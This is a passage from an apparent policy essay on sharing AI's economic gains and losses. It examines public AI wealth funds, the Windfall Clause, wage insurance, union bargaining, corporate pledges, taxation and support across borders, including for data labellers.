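The bill would also give the public power through a commission of seven people, which could use the fund's votes to block decisions, such as ones that would cost many people their jobs. The bill's two aims could conflict, because blocking profitable automation would reduce the dividend. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

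Other proposals are vaguer. OpenAI's paper proposes a public wealth fund that AI companies would help finance and would later pay dividends even to people who own no shares, according to Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund.

An equal dividend is only loosely connected with solidarity, because an investor gets the same $1,000 as a translator he helped to put out of work. Sanders's bill would also put some of the money into health care, education and housing. This spending follows need more closely, since free treatment, for example, goes to people who are ill.

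### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) at Oxford propose that AI companies sign an advance commitment to donate part of any profit so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could explain it. The amount depends on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket, as with an income tax.

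Their example is a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world product is $268 trillion.

| Profits as a share of world product | Rate | Profits in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Over 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

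The company would give away just under 10% of its profit. At lower profits, the clause would require it to give very little. With a world product of roughly $120 trillion, about today's level, a company that earned $200 billion would owe $800 million, or 0.4% of its profit.

The expected cost of signing is low because a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that it would be about $650 million in present value for a company with a 1% chance of such profits. Discounting at exactly the 10% a year they mention gives roughly $1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford. They think the low expected cost would also make the promise lawful under American corporate law, which judges a decision by what managers knew when they made it.

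The clause is closer to solidarity than most corporate giving because of when companies would sign it. If all the leading companies signed before anyone knew which of them would succeed, each would promise to share on the understanding that the others would do the same. But most of the beneficiaries would be outside this agreement and would never have to pay in. A better reason for including them, which O'Keefe and colleagues offer, is that humanity as a whole will have borne the risks of developing the technology.

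### Who is losing so far

Studies published in 2026 disagree about whether AI has already put many people out of work. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported no widespread displacement, but found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. In November, the news site Head Topics reported that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. Something other than AI, such as a weak economy, may therefore explain part of the decline.

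If AI is partly responsible, the French figures suggest that companies are adjusting by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing staff. The losers would then be people who never got a first job, and schemes that respond to dismissals would not reach them.

National unemployment is not a good trigger either. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its proposals to scenarios in which unemployment reaches 5% or 10%. In the first, the company would offer training grants and reward employers who keep their workers. In the second, it would give priority to more generous unemployment insurance. But suppose a country has 170 million workers, including 2 million people in their early twenties in the most exposed jobs. If 19% of those jobs disappeared, 380,000 young people would lose their jobs, but unemployment would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. A trigger based on particular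 age groups and occupations would detect these losses sooner.

### Wage insurance and bargaining

Anthropic also proposes wage insurance, which pays people who lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one part of the difference in wages. If a translator earned 3,000 euros a month and now earns 2,000 in a shop, insurance that covered half the difference would pay her 500 a month. She wouldn't have to prove that she lost her job because of AI. When all workers contribute and only those who lose income receive payments, wage insurance is as clear a case of solidarity as the health fund.

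However, a graduate who has never had a job has no former wage to insure. She may even be worse off if the government rewards employers for keeping their staff, because fewer jobs will open up. She would gain more from a training grant or a subsidy for hiring beginners.

Unions can share losses without waiting for a legislature. Suppose an agency employs 100 translators for 40 hours a week at 36,000 euros a year each, and AI lets it do the same work with 80. It could dismiss 20 people and save 720,000 euros a year. The union might instead negotiate a 32-hour week for everyone, the length OpenAI suggests testing. At the same hourly wage, all 100 would keep their jobs and each would lose 7,200 euros a year. The 80 who would have kept their jobs anyway would give up pay to protect the other 20, which is solidarity between colleagues, but the agency would still save 720,000 euros. If the union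 persuaded the agency to return half of that to the translators, each would lose only 3,600 euros.

AI ethics codes give unions little help with this. Cole and colleagues compared how four sets of AI principles cover work. UNESCO's set calls for a "fair transition" for employees at risk, a term that leaves open who pays. An American presidential order on AI in the federal government does not discuss work.

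To bargain, workers must also be able to find each other. *Artificial intelligence and international solidarity* (Bailliet, 2024), a report to the UN General Assembly, cites research showing that this is difficult on online platforms, which can hire replacements from around the world so easily that workers compete in isolation and hardly develop a common identity. Freelance translators on such a platform could not negotiate the 32-hour week.

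### Gifts and claims

AI companies and their founders have offered to share some of their wealth voluntarily. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing control of the company, Fortune reported in October 2026. In June, the company made a $200 million commitment, with few details at first (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). The stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or $125 for each American, at the $850 billion valuation in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

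People who lose their jobs to AI have no claim to the money the founders have pledged, and the donors decide what it is for. Such gifts can be large, and may well do more good than a badly designed tax. Iside Oprandi, by contrast, was entitled to an indemnity whether or not the Italian ministry wanted to pay it. The people in global health whom Atuire and colleagues interviewed expected solidarity to change who holds power, which a gift does not do if the donor keeps control of the company.

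Some offers may be closer to exchange than to charity or solidarity. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owns part of a company has a reason to protect it. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, regards OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) largely as advertising, published under pressure from competitors and a coming stock market listing. Self-interest doesn't make the proposals bad, and OpenAI concedes that the gains could concentrate in a few firms "like OpenAI", as The Decoder reports. However, the paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", which commits the company to very little.

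A tax makes sharing the gains from AI a duty rather than a gift. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, argue that a tax would protect the public's position as part-owner of AI better than any other method. The Windfall Clause falls between a gift and a tax, since a company is free not to sign it but would be bound once it had. To make that duty effective, the contract would have to name somebody who can sue, because "humanity" can't bring a lawsuit.

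### Incentives, capital flight and ordinary taxes

Critics of these schemes worry that people will build less if they have to share more. The objection applies strongly to Sanders's bill. According to Newsday, new AI companies would owe the tax as soon as they reached the sales threshold. If a company were worth $4 billion at that point, one more dollar of sales would cost its owners $2 billion, so they would have a strong reason to keep sales just below the $200 million threshold. A gradual schedule avoids this problem. Under the Windfall Clause, a company always keeps at least half of each additional dollar, so it never gains by earning less.

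Companies can also move abroad. Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are very different from the industries behind the wealth funds of countries like Norway. One might add that programmers can leave a country, while oil fields can't. Sanders's bill contains rules against moving offshore, but they could hardly apply to a new company founded in Toronto next year. A country can reduce the problem by taxing companies on their sales to its residents, wherever the companies have their headquarters, so that they could avoid the tax only by giving up those customers.

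The harder objection is that ordinary taxes would be enough. If AI companies paid out $700 billion in dividends, a 50% dividend tax would raise the same $350 billion as Sanders's fund, without a commission or a transfer of shares. Taxes on profits would also apply to a bank or warehouse that uses AI to replace its staff. *Democratising AI* reports a concern that taxation may not be enough if a few laboratories monopolise enormous profits, but a legislature that can take half of a company's shares can also raise that company's tax rate.

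Inside a rich country, this objection seems right. Governments there can already tax those who gain and pay people in need, and solidarity is a reason to do more of this. Ordinary taxes help much less in a country whose translators lose work to a foreign model, because its government has to deal with the losses but can tax few of the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues say a main advantage of their clause is that it could distribute money across borders.

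### Sharing across borders

In September 2024, experts advising the United Nations proposed a global fund for AI to bridge the digital divide (UN Geneva, 2024). The fund would come closer to solidarity if states had to contribute by a formula, as the German *Länder* do, rather than voluntarily.

Cecilia Bailliet, the UN's Independent Expert on human rights and international solidarity, says in her report that the fundamental issue is how to get technology companies to accept an obligation to share the risks of AI as well as the benefits. She asked companies how they practise solidarity, and lists 14 answers, including diverse training data, regular audits and staff training on fairness. These are good practices, but hardly any requires a company to bear somebody else's loss. Most of her own recommendations concern participation, audits and complaints. A more expensive one is a UN fund to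 support language models in all languages. Companies have little reason to build a model for a language with 50,000 speakers, so somebody else would have to pay for it.

Poorer countries also contribute to AI. Bailliet notes that AI infrastructure depends on minerals and energy from the global South. People there and elsewhere are often paid little to label images and rate answers that models learn from. Paying them decently is a matter of fairness, since they have earned it, and it need not cost much. If a model required 10 million hours of labelling at $2 an hour, doubling the pay would add $20 million. But the workers can't easily force a company to pay more, because it can move the work to another country. Solidarity would mean that people in a stronger position, such as the company's engineers, supported the labellers' demands at some risk to themselves.

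Free access to models helps countries that could not afford to develop their own. Luengo-Oroz suggests open models for farming in a changing climate and for managing pandemics. But a ministry that downloads a large model still needs chips and electricity to run it, so releasing a model without providing computing power mostly benefits those who already have some. Developers may also publish a model to draw users from a competitor, in which case the benefit to poorer countries is welcome but incidental.

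Of the four ideas in the letter, help in emergencies best fits the definition of solidarity. Luengo-Oroz imagines thousands of fake videos of ethnic violence circulating on election day in a country with a history of genocide. Any country could need help against such an attack, so each has a reason to assist the others and expect the same in return. He does not specify who would declare the emergency. Leaving that to the affected country's government would be dangerous, because it could call genuine videos fake and ask other countries to help suppress them. Bailliet warns that governments can use rules against false news to target their political opponents. An independent body would have to make the decision within hours.

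Civil society groups face the problem of sharing the losses from AI every time they use a chatbot. D64, a German association for internet policy, and nearly 20 other organisations published a white paper on this in January 2026. heise online's *Solidarity in the AI Era* explains that these groups treat solidarity as a central value but often have to rely on commercial systems whose working conditions and energy use they can't control. The white paper recommends open models, fair conditions for the people who label data, and using the time saved for care and personal contact rather than for replacing staff. One association, Digitale Gesellschaft, decided not to use generative AI.

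An open model makes a group less dependent on one supplier, but underpaid workers may have labelled its data too. A group that refuses AI avoids supporting a system it objects to, but this doesn't raise anyone's wages and may harm the group's own clients. Suppose a refugee advice centre can see 30 people a day with a translation program and only 20 without it. Giving up the program would leave ten people a day without advice and the labellers no better off. If the program saves 10,000 euros a year on interpreters, the centre could instead keep it and give 1,000 euros of that to a labellers' union, sharing some of its own gain with people whose work it relies on.
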